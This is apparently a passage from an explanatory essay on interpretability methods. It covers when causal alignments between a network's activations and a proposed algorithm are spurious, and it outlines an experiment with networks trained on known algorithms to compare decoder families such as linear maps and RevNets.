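Researchers disagree about when such an alignment is spurious. According to *Parasite Features*, Aleksandar Makelov and others in 2024 described a related illusion that combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that an explanation isn't wrong just because it uses directions the later layers ignore. On Geiger and colleagues' minimal view, the carry alignment would still count as an implementation to the extent that it gives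 control. It fails as an explanation if the model's ordinary answers don't depend on it.

### An experiment that could discriminate

The addition example suggests that predicting the mistakes the network makes on its own would be a stricter test than new swaps. If Llama uses the carry that the map reads, its answers should tend to be off by 10 when the map reads the carry wrongly. If Llama doesn't use that carry, those answers should usually be right. Llama makes few mistakes on two-digit sums, so the test would need harder problems or a little noise in the activations.

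To compare whole families of maps, researchers would need networks whose algorithms they already know:

1. Train networks to solve the six-object task with each of the two algorithms. In half of the networks, put the variables in separate units, as in the 2025 experiment. In the other half, train the network to store them in a nonlinear code chosen beforehand.
2. Make copies with extra units that record the other algorithm's variables but have no effect on the output.
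3. Train maps from each family on some objects and test the swaps on new ones. Include pairs in which the base and the source are identical.
4. Add noise to the activations, and use each map's readings to predict which answers the network will get wrong without any swap.

A family is too strict if it rejects the built-in algorithm when the code is nonlinear, and too generous if it accepts the other algorithm or relies on the extra units. Linear maps would probably be too strict for some of the nonlinear codes, and large RevNets would probably accept both algorithms, at least in the swap tests. The best candidates may be maps with a specific nonlinear structure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) mentions maps that project activations onto circles or onion representations.

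Such an experiment could rule out many decoder families, as the test with new names ruled out the alignments with an untrained network. It probably wouldn't leave exactly one, because several families could recover the same codes and make the same predictions. The results would apply to an ordinary language model only if it stores its variables in codes like those in the test networks, and researchers want a decoder partly to find out whether it does.
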